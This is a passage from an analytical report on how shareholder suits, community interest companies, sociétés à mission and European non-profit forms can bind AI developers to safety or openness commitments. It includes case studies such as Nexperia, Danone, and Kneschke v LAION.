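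This disagreement matters for AI developers that publish rules for their own conduct. If a board promised not to release any model above a stated level of danger and then released one, a shareholder could, on Carnwath's reasoning, ask a court to declare that the directors had no reasonable plan for keeping the company's promise. The judge's reasoning makes the promise one consideration among many, and the board may depart from it for business reasons. The High Court applied the judge's reasoning, so for now shareholders can enforce little of a safety policy that is outside the articles.

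### McGaughey v USS

The Universities Superannuation Scheme (USS) is Britain's largest pension fund. Two of its members, Ewan McGaughey and Neil Davies, sued the directors of its trustee company to reverse cuts of roughly 30% to pensions and make the fund sell its fossil fuel assets (McGaughey 2025, *Fossil fuel divestment, directors’ duties, and derivative claims*).

The claimants could not use Part 11 because belonging to the pension scheme did not make them members of the trustee company. According to Pensions Barrister's *McGaughey v USS Ltd* (2023), the trustee is a company limited by guarantee, and its only members were its directors. The claimants therefore relied on the older common law, and the Court of Appeal dismissed their case in July 2023. Climate Litigation Database's *McGaughey & Davies v. Universities Superannuation Scheme Limited* records the court's view that a derivative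 claim is an exceptional remedy for a wrong that would otherwise have no remedy. The claimants were really challenging the fund's investment policy, and should have done so directly.

A guarantee company with a similar membership could run an AI laboratory. Only its directors could use Part 11 to sue a fellow director. The laboratory's donors and intended beneficiaries would be in an even weaker position than the pension savers, who at least had rights under a trust.

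McGaughey also describes how USS later gave way out of court. By then there had been years of strikes, the financial markets had changed sharply, and a court had granted permission to appeal, so it is hard to tell how much the lawsuit contributed.

### Germany and France

In Germany, a stock corporation's supervisory board represents it in claims against its managers and makes the first decision about whether to sue. The Federal Court of Justice held in *ARAG/Garmenbeck* (1997) that the board must normally pursue claims that are likely to succeed. Volkswagen's supervisory board did this after the diesel emissions scandal, and the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, agreed in 2021 to pay €11.2 million. The system works less well when the supervisory board approved the managers' conduct.

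Shareholders can then use section 148 of the Stock Corporation Act. Together they must hold at least 1% of the share capital, or shares with a nominal value of at least €100,000. If each share has a nominal value of €1 and a market price of €50, the shares needed to meet the second threshold are worth €5 million. The shareholders must have bought their shares before they could have learned of the alleged breach from public information, so a campaigner who buys a share afterwards does not qualify. They must also have asked the company to sue and given it reasonable time to do so.

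The court then looks for facts suggesting that the company suffered loss through dishonesty or a gross breach of the law or the articles. Ordinary bad judgment is not enough, and overriding interests of the company can still defeat the claim. An AI developer that releases an untested model in clear breach of its articles might commit a gross breach, but the company has no loss to recover until the release costs it money.

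Claims are much easier to start in France. Under article L225-252 of the Commercial Code, a single shareholder can bring the company's claim for damages against its directors without a minimum holding or the court's permission. The articles cannot make this right depend on a shareholders' vote, and a vote cannot extinguish the claim. The grounds include breach of the articles as well as mismanagement, so a purpose written into the articles is directly relevant. The same rules apply to managers of a simplified joint-stock company, the form that Mistral uses.

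A shareholder who sues on the company's behalf in France pays for the lawyers, but any damages go to the company. French courts also do not order the wide disclosure of documents that an American claimant can obtain. Shareholders with 5% of a company can ask a court to appoint an expert to examine particular management decisions, but a small investor in Mistral could not do that alone.

### The Dutch inquiry and Nexperia

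Dutch law has no general derivative claim, but it does have an inquiry procedure before the Enterprise Chamber, a specialised part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. An applicant must show well-founded reasons to doubt the company's policy or the way it is run. The chamber can then appoint investigators, and if they find mismanagement, it can annul decisions, dismiss directors or appoint temporary ones. It can also impose provisional measures while the case continues.

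Shareholders in a listed company need 1% of the capital or shares worth €20 million to apply, while those in a small private company generally need 10%. The company itself and trade unions can also apply, as can the public prosecutor in the public interest. The articles can extend the right to anyone else. A Dutch AI developer could therefore use its articles to let an independent safety institute apply directly to the court, which a British company cannot do through its articles.

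The chamber acted quickly at Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. On 1 October 2025 Nexperia's chief legal officer applied to the chamber in the company's name, with the support of other executives. They alleged that the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, had a conflict of interest because he made Nexperia order far more silicon wafers than it needed from a factory he controlled. The chamber suspended him the same day. After a hearing it appointed an independent director with a deciding vote and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator. In February 2026 it ordered a full investigation and kept these measures in place.

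News reports often confused the court case with a separate order from the Dutch government, which used an emergency law on the supply of goods to restrict changes at Nexperia. The minister suspended that order in November 2025, but the court's measures continued. The case shows that a European court can quickly take control of a technology company away from its owner. But it involved alleged self-dealing and senior insiders who could provide documents. A complaint that managers had underestimated the danger of an AI model would be harder to prove.

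### How often anyone sues

*Private Enforcement of Corporate Law*, by John Armour, Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and colleagues (2009), searched British court filings from 2004 to 2006 and found almost no lawsuits accusing directors of public companies of breaching their duties. Those filings predate Part 11, but the new procedure has not led to a large increase in claims against listed companies.

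Shareholder suits are also rare in continental Europe. Only a handful of applications have been reported under Germany's section 148, in force since 2005. Martin Gelter's *Why Do Shareholder Derivative Suits Remain Rare in Continental Europe?* (2012) points to ownership thresholds, the cost of suing and shareholders' poor access to information. France supports the last two explanations, because suits are uncommon there even though a shareholder needs only one share to sue. The Dutch procedure is used more often, with dozens of requests in a typical year, many from feuding owners of private companies.

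Shareholders file few claims, so an AI developer's board can expect pressure from investors, regulators and the press long before it faces a shareholder in court. The low numbers may understate the risk to directors, since some disputes settle before anyone files a claim.

### A small shareholder sues Larkfield

Suppose Larkfield has listed in London as Larkfield AI plc, with 400 million shares at £5 each. A retired engineer who belongs to a group that campaigns on AI safety holds 200 of them, worth £1,000. Larkfield has released a model that, according to a leaked test summary, could help an attacker shut down a national power grid. Nobody has yet used it that way. Larkfield promises in its annual report that it "manages catastrophic risk responsibly", and 91% of votes at the last general meeting supported its safety strategy. Its articles contain no safety purpose.

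The engineer is a member and alleges a breach of duty, so she satisfies section 260. Her claim under section 172 is weak because the leaked summary suggests only that the board knew about the danger, not that it acted dishonestly. Under section 174, she has to show that no reasonable board could have released the model.

The claim will most likely fail at this stage, when the court considers only the written evidence. She has only a summary and her own opinion, and experts disagree about how to measure catastrophic risk, much as Shell's critics disagreed with its board about how to reach net zero. An affidavit from someone who has run safety tests at a leading laboratory would help, particularly if it explained why competent developers would have held the model back. Minutes showing that the directors never received the full results would help more, because it is easier to prove that directors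 failed to ask for information than that they judged it badly.

If she got past that stage, the judge would ask whether a director following section 172 would sue Larkfield's whole board. Larkfield has lost no money, so there are no damages to recover. An order to "manage catastrophic risk properly" would be as vague as the one ClientEarth wanted. She would do better to ask the court to order Larkfield to withdraw the model until a named laboratory has repeated a specified test.

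Larkfield would also point to her £1,000 stake and her campaigning as signs that she was not acting in good faith. Letters from pension funds with 15% of the shares would be a good reply if the letters supported the lawsuit itself and not just safer AI. The 91% vote would still count against her unless she could show that the board had hidden the test results from shareholders before the vote. If she lost, she might have to pay Larkfield's costs.

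Investors might have a better claim if the danger became public and the share price fell. Ferran and Schilling de Carvalho (2025), in *Reconciling Shareholder Primacy and the Interests of People and Planet*, point to section 90A of the Financial Services and Markets Act, which covers misleading disclosures by listed companies. Tesco settled a claim of this kind for £193 million in 2020. Such a claim compensates investors for their losses but does not take the model off the market.

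Her position would be far stronger if Larkfield's articles contained the rule that no model may be released before an independent body has tested it. She would then have to prove only that the test had not happened. Section 40 of the Companies Act preserves a member's right to ask a court to stop directors from exceeding their powers, and she could do so in her own name without permission under Part 11. But she would have to learn of the release in time to stop it, and the right does not apply if Larkfield is already legally bound to deliver the model to a customer.

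## Choosing a statutory mission form: community interest company or société à mission

Larkfield's engineer would have had a good case only if the company's members had already put a precise rule in the articles. Britain and France also offer ready-made ways to build a mission into a company. A British community interest company, or CIC, has an asset lock, which limits how much of its wealth can reach its owners and so removes much of the reason to abandon the mission. A French société à mission can pay its owners as freely as any other company, but it writes its mission into its articles and hires an outside body to verify its progress, which makes the mission harder to abandon quietly.

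### The community interest test

The *Companies (Audit, Investigations and Community Enterprise) Act 2004* created the community interest company (CIC). In most respects a CIC is an ordinary limited company, with shareholders or guarantors, but the law prescribes some of its articles. A private CIC's name must end with "community interest company" or "c.i.c." (or the Welsh equivalent), so anyone can tell from the register whether a developer is a CIC, and DeepMind Technologies Limited, for example, is not one.

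To register, a company must satisfy the Regulator of Community Interest Companies that a reasonable person "might consider" its activities to be for the community's benefit. The word "might" sets a low bar. The community can be the whole population or a section of it, in Britain or abroad, so an AI developer could name the public at large. According to the official *Community Interest Companies Guidance*, a company fails this test if it serves only the members of one body or the employees of one employer.

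An AI safety group that exists to lobby for a licensing law cannot be a CIC, because the law excludes political campaigning organisations and treats many political activities as bringing the community no benefit. A laboratory that tests models and sometimes answers a government consultation would probably not be excluded, because the rules allow political activity that is incidental to other work.

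The test also does little to hold a company to its original mission. Members can change a CIC's activities by special resolution, subject to the regulator's checks. A CIC that began by testing AI systems for dangerous behaviour could switch to selling tutoring software to schools and still benefit the community. A founder who cares about safety in particular needs an entrenched clause like the one Larkfield lacked.

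### What the asset lock holds, and what it lets go

A CIC must keep its assets for the community's benefit once it has met its debts. It can transfer them for full market value. It can transfer them for less to another asset-locked body, such as a charity or another CIC, but it needs the regulator's consent if its articles do not name that body. It can also transfer them for less if this benefits the community and the regulator consents.

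For an AI developer, the exception for full market value matters most. A CIC could sell the weights of a dangerous model to the highest bidder, provided that it received a fair price and kept the money, because the asset lock preserves the value of the company's assets without protecting the public from whoever buys them.

The rules are harder to apply when a CIC gives a model away. A CIC that publishes its weights for anyone to download receives nothing for them, but the release may not count as a transfer, since the company still owns the weights. The guidance is written with buildings and equipment in mind, rather than files that a company can share and still keep. A developer that plans open releases should settle the question with the regulator before it registers.

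A CIC's creditors have a claim on its assets before the community does. The CIC Regulator's *Asset locked body mystery revealed* (2019) explains that a CIC must honour its contracts even if this uses up its assets. A CIC that borrowed to pay for computing power and pledged its model weights as security could therefore lose them to the lender if it defaulted.

### £1 million of profit

A CIC limited by guarantee has no shares, so it cannot pay dividends to investors. A CIC with shares chooses between two sets of articles. One allows dividends only to asset-locked bodies, while the other also allows capped dividends to private investors.

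*The Community Interest Company Regulations 2005* set that cap at 35% of the company's distributable profits. They originally also limited the dividend on each share to a percentage of what its holder had paid for it, set five points above the Bank of England's base rate. Pioneers Post's *New rules could 'open the investment floodgates' for Community Interest Companies* (2013) reported the regulator's conclusion that having both caps discouraged investors. *The Community Interest Company (Amendment) Regulations 2014* removed the per-share limit, but the 35% cap remains.

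Suppose Larkfield had started as a CIC, with the founder holding 60 shares and the investor 40, and now has £1 million of distributable profits. It can pay at most £350,000 in dividends, £210,000 to the founder and £140,000 to the investor. The other £650,000 stays in the company. But if Larkfield had lost £8 million in its early years, it could pay nothing, because distributable profits are total past profits minus total past losses. An AI start-up may be unable to pay dividends for years for this reason.

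The same definition loosens the cap. As the regulations are worded, the £650,000 that Larkfield kept counts again the following year, so it could then pay out 35% of it, or £227,500, even with no new profit. The guidance describes the remaining 65% as going back into the company or to the community, but the regulations seem only to slow its withdrawal.

Lenders face fewer limits, because a CIC can pay ordinary commercial interest and a 20% cap applies only to loans whose interest depends on the company's performance.

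### A £100 million sale

Suppose the founder paid £60 for 60 shares in Larkfield and the investor paid £2 million for the other 40. A larger company then offers £100 million for Larkfield. If Larkfield were an ordinary company, the buyer could purchase all the shares and the two owners would divide the price.

If Larkfield is a CIC and sells its business, the £100 million goes to the company. We assume that £82 million remains after tax and debts, made up of £80 million of distributable profits and the investor's £2 million. If the company is wound up, its members can get back no more than the paid-up value of their shares, including any premium. The rest goes to the asset-locked body named in the articles or, if none is named, to one the regulator chooses.

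| What happens | Founder receives | Investor receives | Nominated body receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company: the owners sell their shares | £60 million | £40 million | Nothing |
| CIC: sells its business and winds up | £60 | £2 million | £80 million |
| CIC: sells its business, pays one full dividend and winds up | £16.8 million | £13.2 million | £52 million |

In the last row, 35% of the £80 million appears to be available as a dividend because the regulations do not distinguish a gain on a sale from trading profit. A regulator who saw this as a way around the lock could restrict the payment to protect the company's property. The company cannot avoid the lock by buying back its own shares, because there too it may pay no more than their paid-up value.

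A buyer could instead offer the two owners £100 million for their shares. The owners could legally keep it all, because the regulations' limits on what a CIC pays its members don't apply to what a buyer pays for their shares. But if Larkfield earned £1 million a year, an annual dividend of £350,000 would take more than 280 years to repay the buyer. The buyer might still pay something for the power to appoint the directors and decide what Larkfield researches.

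It could not remove the lock even by a unanimous vote of its members, which would be enough to remove an entrenched purpose. Under section 53 of the 2004 Act, a CIC can stop being one only by dissolving, by becoming a charity or, if regulations permit, by becoming a registered society (a type of cooperative or community body). It can never return to being an ordinary company.

Becoming a community interest company is much easier than ceasing to be one. An ordinary company can convert by special resolution, and 120 did so in the year to March 2025. Holders of 15% of the shares who did not vote for the change have 28 days to ask a court to cancel it, so a venture fund that recognises the consequences late will have very little time to object.

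### A regulator with the power to sue

CICs have a regulator who can act from outside the company, as no one could in the British shareholder cases. The regulator can bring a claim in the company's name, but must then cover the company's costs. The regulator can also investigate the company, appoint a director whom the members cannot remove, dismiss existing directors, hand the business to a manager and block payments.

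Under the 2004 Act, the regulator may use these powers only as far as necessary to maintain confidence in CICs. To replace the directors, it needs a further reason, such as misconduct, mismanagement, a threat to the company's property or failure to meet the community interest test. Releasing a dangerous model might count as mismanagement, but the regulator would have to judge that while knowing far less about the model than the directors.

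In practice the regulator rarely intervenes. The *Regulator of Community Interest Companies Annual Report 2024 to 2025* (2025) records 37,081 CICs, 36 complaints and no formal investigations. The office spent £380,212 that year, or about £10 per company. It was not set up to examine an AI laboratory, and the report's case studies describe children's sport, a repair café, outdoor swimming and outdoor education.

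Preston (2026) argues in *We need pumped up CICs regulation, not a watered-down watchdog* that complaints are few because the public does not know the regulator exists. He notes that the Fundraising Regulator, which polices charitable appeals, received 73 complaints about CICs in a year, twice as many as the CIC regulator. The CIC regulator, Andy King, also runs Companies House, the register of more than five million businesses, and the government plans to merge the two offices. King took over only in February 2026 and may prove more active. For now, a CIC's mission depends mainly on the lock and on whoever the members choose as directors. The lock needs no oversight as long as the directors obey the law.

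### What French law asks of every company

France's PACTE law of 2019 created the société à mission and also changed the duties of ordinary companies. Article 1833 of the Civil Code now requires every company's managers to run it in its own interest while considering the social and environmental issues its activity raises. Dondero (2023), in *Le droit français des sociétés depuis la loi PACTE*, points out that these few words applied to millions of legal entities at once. Mistral's managers must therefore consider how a new model might affect the public. They can still release the model after considering this, as British directors could under their duty to have regard to the community. A court cannot annul the managers' decision solely because they neglected the French duty.

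Article 1835 lets a company go further by putting a *raison d'être*, or reason for being, in its articles. According to the bill, as quoted by Desbarats, this consists of principles that the company adopts and to which it "intends" to devote resources. A company can intend to spend money on safety and still spend very little. But because the *raison d'être* is in the articles, shareholders can sue the managers for breaching it.

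To call itself a société à mission, a company must meet the further conditions in article L. 210-10 of the Commercial Code:

1. Its articles state a *raison d'être*.
2. They also state one or more social and environmental objectives.
3. They set up a mission committee, separate from the board and with at least one employee on it, which monitors the objectives and reports every year to the shareholders' meeting that approves the accounts.
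4. An independent body verifies whether the company is carrying out the objectives and gives an opinion, which the company attaches to the committee's report.
5. The company declares its status to the court clerk, who publishes it in the trade register.

Companies with fewer than 50 permanent employees can replace the committee with a single person, who may be an employee.

A société à mission keeps its existing form, its shares and its freedom to pay dividends. French law doesn't reserve any of its profit for the mission, and if the company is sold, the owners keep the full price. The Observatoire des sociétés à mission's *Portrait des sociétés à mission* (2021) claims that a mission in the articles puts social and environmental performance on the same level as economic performance. None of the five conditions for the status requires that, so a founder who wants safety to rank above revenue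 has to write that ranking into the objectives.

### Verification, and the loss of a label

Management chooses the verifier unless the articles provide otherwise. The first verification must take place within 18 months of the published declaration, and later ones at least every two years, with more time for small companies. That pace suits a food company's packaging targets, but an AI developer could train, release and withdraw a model between two verifications.

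The mission committee can act sooner, because it can carry out any check it considers useful and must receive any document it needs to monitor the mission. ClientEarth had to build its case against Shell's board mostly from public documents, whereas a mission committee could demand a model's full test results the week they arrived. The committee cannot stop the model's release, but its annual report goes to the shareholders, any of whom could use it as evidence in a claim against the managers.

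The status carries its own mild sanction. Under Article L210-11 of the French Commercial Code, the public prosecutor or any interested person can go to court if the company no longer meets a condition of the status or if the verifier finds that it is not respecting an objective. The judge can order the company to remove the words "société à mission" from its documents and websites, with a financial penalty if it does not comply. The judge cannot use this procedure to make the company pursue its mission.

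This follows from the way Parliament designed the status. Dubost (2019), in *Amendement no 1061*, drafted it as permission to make a public claim, so a company that breaks the conditions loses the right to make it. The wording lets more people go to court than a British derivative claim does. A competitor who has lost customers to a wrongly labelled company has an obvious interest, but a campaign group on AI safety would have to persuade the judge that it has one.

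The procedure also depends on people being able to read the verifier's opinion. KPMG (2023) examined the reports of 50 sociétés à mission and found that 56% left the opinion out, even though publication is compulsory. Almost all the companies had appointed a mission committee, including small ones that did not have to, so they were more willing to set up internal oversight than to show its results. KPMG did not compare the verifiers' conclusions, so its figures do not show how often verifiers find a failure. The figures also date from a time when many companies were going through their first verification.

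Roughly 2,000 French companies, most of them small, had société à mission status by early 2025. Some supporters of the status now want to make a mission compulsory for large companies. The Fondation Jean-Jaurès (2026), a think tank close to the French left, proposes that large companies adopt a mission and present it for debate at the annual general meeting. This would cover AI developers whose owners would never adopt a mission voluntarily. But the debate would also give investors a chance to object, and investors in an AI company may object to caution as readily as to recklessness.

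### Danone

The food group Danone became the first listed French company to adopt the status in June 2020, when more than 99% of the votes at its annual meeting supported the change. Its chairman and chief executive, Emmanuel Faber, told shareholders they had toppled a statue of Milton Friedman, the economist who argued that a company's social responsibility is to increase its profits.

Danone's shares were doing worse than Nestlé's and Unilever's. In November 2020 Faber announced a reorganisation that would cut up to 2,000 jobs. Two investment funds, Bluebell Capital and Artisan Partners, pressed for new leadership, and the board removed Faber in March 2021, less than nine months after the vote.

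Critics of the status took this as proof that it offers no protection once returns disappoint. Bluebell, however, argued that Faber had failed to balance shareholder returns with sustainability, and it did not ask Danone to give up its mission. Defenders of the status point out that Danone kept the mission and its committee under the next chief executive, which suggests that the mission was not just Faber's project.

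Both accounts fit the law. A French board can dismiss a chief executive whatever the articles say about the environment, and the mission committee has no vote on the dismissal. Removing the mission would have taken two thirds of the votes at a shareholders' meeting, and no one tried. Danone's case is therefore little evidence of what happens when investors want to remove the mission itself. If an AI developer holds back dangerous models mainly because its founder is cautious, this status will not keep the founder in charge.

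### Probabl and Mistral

The Paris company Probabl maintains scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library used worldwide. Inria, the French national institute for computer science, spun Probabl off in 2023 "as a mission driven company", according to scikit-learn's *Institutional support*. Varoquaux, one of Probabl's founders, calls it "a mission-driven enterprise" in *Promoting open source from Inria to Probabl*.

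Those phrases can translate société à mission, but companies without that status use them as well. A company must declare the status in the trade register to have it, so anyone who relies on Probabl's promises should look for that entry and then read the objectives in the company's articles.

Probabl describes its mission as developing and sustaining a full set of open-source tools, with the French government's backing. That mission could easily be turned into an objective that a verifier could test, for example by checking whether scikit-learn is still available under an open licence and how many people the company pays to maintain it. Varoquaux recalls that the government wanted private investment to support the plan. A société à mission can offer investors a normal return, which a CIC cannot.

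Mistral's mission more clearly needs checking against its articles. The company says its mission is to "make frontier AI open to all" and to solve the world's hardest problems. Its *Legal notice* lists it as a simplified joint-stock company, number 952 418 325 on the Paris register. This form lets the founders and investors write most of the company's internal rules, including the majority needed to change the articles.

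The notice does not mention société à mission status, but Mistral may still have it, because companies with the status do not have to advertise it. Mistral's articles, which are on the public register, would show whether openness is one of its legal objectives or only a promise on its website.

Even if it were written into the articles, "open to all" would be hard to verify. In February 2024 Mistral released its Mistral Large model without publishing the weights. A verifier could call that a breach, because outsiders could not run or study the model themselves. Mistral could answer that anyone could pay to use it. An objective to publish the weights of every model within a year of its release would remove this ambiguity, and investors would know exactly what they were giving up.

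### Three sizes of developer

For a research group of twenty people living on grants, a CIC limited by guarantee is a sensible choice. The group has no investors, and according to the guidance, funders tend to prefer this type. The asset lock assures them that nobody will take the value of what they paid for as private profit. The group needs to be sure it will never need to sell shares, because a guarantee company cannot later become a company limited by shares. It also gives up the tax advantages of a charity, since the 2004 Act does not allow a CIC to be a charity. If the group studies dangerous capabilities, its articles should restrict who may buy or license its models, because the asset lock doesn't restrict this.

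A start-up that wants venture capital can hardly use a CIC. A venture fund expects most of its investments to fail and relies on large gains from a few sales or listings to cover the losses. The CIC's asset lock removes the prospect of such gains, both for the fund and for employees who accept shares in place of salary. The société à mission suits this kind of start-up much better if the founders write objectives precise enough for a verifier to find that the company has missed them. They should also let the mission committee choose the verifier, and require an outside guardian's consent to any change in the mission. If they leave these details to the standard forms, a buyer who acquires enough votes can remove the mission soon after the purchase.

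A British start-up cannot register as a société à mission, but it can copy most of the form's features. Its articles can state a purpose under section 172(2), include a rule on outside testing, and create a committee with a right to see the test results. The French public prosecutor would have no power over the company, but that power extends only to the use of the label.

The cost of frontier models rules out a CIC for almost any developer that depends on investors. Suppose an investor pays £100 million for 20% of the shares and wants £10 million a year. With dividends capped at 35% of profits, the investor receives 7% of them, so the company must earn about £143 million a year to pay that amount. An ordinary company that paid out all its profits would need to earn £50 million. Salaries are another obstacle, because a CIC must keep its directors' pay reasonable, and leading AI researchers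 who also sit on the board may earn far more elsewhere.

A frontier developer could become a société à mission without losing its investors, but the threat of losing the label is unlikely to make it delay a model worth billions. The main benefit would be the mission committee's access to documents, especially if the articles required its report to be published before each release instead of once a year. A CIC could still be useful as the company's guardian, holding a single share with a veto over changes to the mission. The developer's articles would have to forbid the CIC from selling that share, because the asset lock would allow a sale at full market value.

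## Choosing a non-profit form for open AI research in Europe

A research group that gives its models away has no profits to share, so it can do without shareholders. No investors can then vote to abandon its mission, but the group still depends on members, donors or partners who may change their minds. The legal form determines which of them makes the final decisions. A group's non-profit status can also affect which data it may copy. The photographer Robert Kneschke has taken this question to Germany's highest civil court in his case against the dataset association LAION.

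### The forms on offer

France offers the most legal forms to choose from. Admical's *Tableau comparatif des véhicules juridiques dédiés au mécénat* (2026) compares six vehicles for charitable giving, and the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche's *Guide de la fondation de coopération scientifique* (2024) lists further types of foundation for universities, hospitals and joint research. The table covers the forms that an AI group is most likely to consider in France and neighbouring countries.

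| Form | Who controls it | What favourable tax status demands | Owning a company or selling results |
|---|---|---|---|
| German registered association (e.V.) | Members, who elect the board | Charitable purposes only, no profits for members, an asset lock | Allowed if business stays secondary to the purpose |
| German charitable limited company (gGmbH) | Shareholders, who appoint and instruct the managers | The same | Allowed, but profits must serve the charitable purpose |
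| French association | Members, under rules they largely write themselves | Work in the general interest, run by people with no financial stake in it | Allowed, but members cannot share the profits |
| French endowment fund | A board whose first members the founders choose | The same | Allowed within its articles, but it needs special permission to take public money |
| French foundation recognised as being of public utility | A board on which founders sit with outsiders, after the state approves the articles | The same | Allowed within its purpose |
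| Dutch foundation | The board | At least 90% of its work must serve the public | Allowed, but it cannot pay profits to its founders or board |
| Belgian international association (AISBL) | Members and board, as the articles divide the powers | Business must not dominate its work | Allowed, but it cannot distribute profits |
| Consortium with no legal entity | The partners, by contract | Whatever applies to each partner | Each partner owns and sells what it produces |

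German law protects an association's purpose unusually well. Under section 33 of the Civil Code, changing the purpose requires the consent of every member, including those who miss the meeting, while other amendments need three quarters of the votes cast. But the articles can lower both requirements. The board of a Dutch foundation can amend the articles only if the articles give it that power. A Belgian international association needs a royal decree to be formed and the government's approval to change its purpose.

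In Germany the asset lock comes from tax law. A charitable association or company must state in its articles that its assets will go to charitable purposes if it dissolves. If the members later delete that clause, the tax office can reassess the past ten years as if the clause had never been there. The tax office therefore enforces the lock from outside the organization, but it looks mainly at where the money goes. A laboratory that published its papers but kept its model weights secret would probably still count as promoting research.

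A charity can also earn money. A German research body funded mainly by grants and donations can do paid contract research without paying tax on it. Selling access to a finished model is more likely to count as an ordinary taxable business.

### What LAION, ELLIS and the others chose

LAION is a German registered association that publishes free datasets for training AI models. Its founders first met on 7 July 2021, according to the Hamburg regional court's judgment (LG Hamburg, 2024). Its funding has come from donations and research grants, and its members elect its board.

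ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers founded in 2018, uses several legal forms. Most of its local units are part of a university and follow that university's rules. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen is a charitable limited company, which the Hector Foundation backed with €100 million, and the unit in Alicante is a Spanish foundation. The rules that bind ELLIS to a promise therefore depend on which body made it.

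BigScience, a year-long workshop of more than 1,000 researchers, never had a legal entity. The company Hugging Face and two French supercomputing bodies started it in 2021. The researchers used a public grant of computing time worth about €3 million to train BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. They organized themselves into working groups, and no board was legally responsible for the whole project.

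OpenEuroLLM, which began in February 2025, also has no legal personality, but contracts bind each partner for as long as the project lasts. The partners are twenty universities, companies and computing centres, coordinated by Charles University in Prague, that are building open language models for European languages. They have a grant agreement with the EU, which pays €20.6 million of the €37.4 million budget, and they contract with one another to settle how they work together.

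Kyutai, a Paris laboratory known for its voice models, calls itself a non-profit. Patel (2023) reported that the telecoms group Iliad and the shipping company CMA CGM would each contribute €100 million of its €300 million, and that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt would add an undisclosed sum. Kyutai (2023) thanked Schmidt and the billionaires behind the two companies, Xavier Niel and Rodolphe Saadé, as its "founding donors". These terms don't identify Kyutai's legal form, because an association, an endowment fund or a foundation could use them. France's *Journal officiel* publishes a notice when an association or endowment fund is created, and Kyutai's articles would show whether the donors also choose its board.

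### Kneschke v LAION

In the second half of 2021, LAION used an American list of image addresses and descriptions to download the images. It used software to check whether each description matched its image, then published the addresses and descriptions of the 5.85 billion pairs that passed. The dataset contains no images, as *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) by CEPIC, a trade body for picture agencies, explains. The article reproduces the Federal Court of Justice's summary of the case.

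One of the downloads was a preview of a photograph by Kneschke. It came from the website of a picture agency whose terms banned automated programs. Kneschke sued for an injunction against the copying.

LAION needed an exception to copyright because it had no licence. According to The IPKat (2024), a blog on intellectual property, the regional court considered three exceptions and quickly rejected the one for temporary copies. The other two concern text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find information such as patterns. Section 44b of the German Copyright Act lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for this purpose unless the rightsholder has reserved the use, with a machine-readable notice if the work is online. Section 60d lets research organizations copy works for scientific research, and rightsholders cannot opt out.

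The regional court dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024. It relied on section 60d and did not decide whether section 44b applied, though it suggested that a ban written in ordinary language might count as machine-readable.

The appeal court also ruled for LAION, on 10 December 2025, but under both section 44b and section 60d. According to the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), the agency's reservation counted as Kneschke's own but was not machine-readable, so section 44b allowed the copying. The court also treated making the dataset as applied research under section 60d. heise online's *AI Training* reports that the court allowed a further appeal because no higher court had yet ruled on copyright and AI training.

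The Federal Court of Justice heard that appeal on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction, so the remaining question is whether an exception justified it. Kneschke's lawyer argued that comparing one image with one caption is not data mining, because mining requires large amounts of data. LAION's lawyer called it a textbook example of data mining. Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training* adds that the judges may first have to refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice, which could take a long time. The court did not rule that day, and Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the decision.

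### What non-profit status changed

Under the appeal court's reasoning, a commercial company that made the same copy in 2021 would also have won, because section 44b is open to everyone. LAION's status would have decided the case if the agency had posted a valid machine-readable ban. LAION could then still have copied the photograph without paying under section 60d, but a company would have had to leave it out.

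To obtain that advantage under Section 60d, an institution must do scientific research and either pursue non-commercial purposes, put all its profits back into research, or work under a public-interest mandate that the state recognizes. Registering as an association is not enough, and a charitable limited company can qualify just as easily. The research must also be real, and in Hamburg the parties disputed the purpose of LAION's activity.

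A research organization loses the exception if a private company, such as a donor, has decisive influence over it and also gets preferential access to its results. The appeal court found no such influence at LAION. The dataset was available to everyone, including commercial developers.

Photographers' groups object that this makes the distinction between commercial and non-commercial copying meaningless. A non-profit copies the pictures without payment, and companies then train on the dataset, as the developers of Stable Diffusion and Midjourney did with LAION's. photoscala's *OLG-Urteil im Fall LAION* (2026) reports that the picture creators' group AG Bildkunst called the ruling a guide to circumventing copyright. The objection has force, since the dataset can save companies the work of collecting and filtering. But LAION passes on links, so a company that wants the pictures must still download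 them and have its own legal ground for doing so.

The ruling also concerns only the making of a dataset. In a separate case, now under appeal, a Munich court held that section 44b covers copies made while preparing training data but not those made in training a model. LAION's victories therefore may not protect a non-profit when it trains models.

### Kyutai and Gradium

Kyutai released its voice models openly and allowed commercial use. In September 2025 three of its scientists, Neil Zeghidour, Laurent Mazaré and Alexandre Défossez, founded the start-up Gradium with a former Google engineer to turn the research into products. Gradium raised $70 million from investors including Niel, Saadé and Schmidt.

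According to Sifted's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt backs voice AI startup Gradium* (2025), Kyutai holds shares in Gradium, which has access to Kyutai's ongoing research. Zeghidour says the arrangement will help pay for that research, because non-profits struggle to raise the money needed for AI training. If Gradium succeeds, Kyutai could earn money from its shares without having to close its models.

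Sifted does not give the terms that determine how good the deal is for Kyutai, such as the size of its stake in Gradium and whether Gradium sees results before the public does. The same three people are donors to Kyutai and investors in Gradium, so they gain personally if Kyutai accepts a small stake or gives Gradium early access to its work. A non-profit's articles can address this conflict by requiring an independent valuation and barring anyone with a stake in the spin-out from voting on the deal, but they cannot stop the scientists from leaving.

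The spin-out could also affect Kyutai's right to mine data under an EU directive's rule on decisive influence and preferential access. Early access to unpublished research could count as preferential, but Gradium would also need decisive influence over Kyutai, and Kyutai's shares in the start-up instead give it influence over Gradium. The risk would be greater if Kyutai's corporate donors controlled its board and received its results early.

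Kyutai depends on one donor, Niel, for computing as well as money. Niel said that Scaleway, Iliad's cloud division, would supply the laboratory with Nvidia chips at cost, according to The Decoder's *French AI lab Kyutai secures $330 million*. A disagreement with him could therefore threaten both the laboratory's funding and its computing.

### When nobody holds the licence

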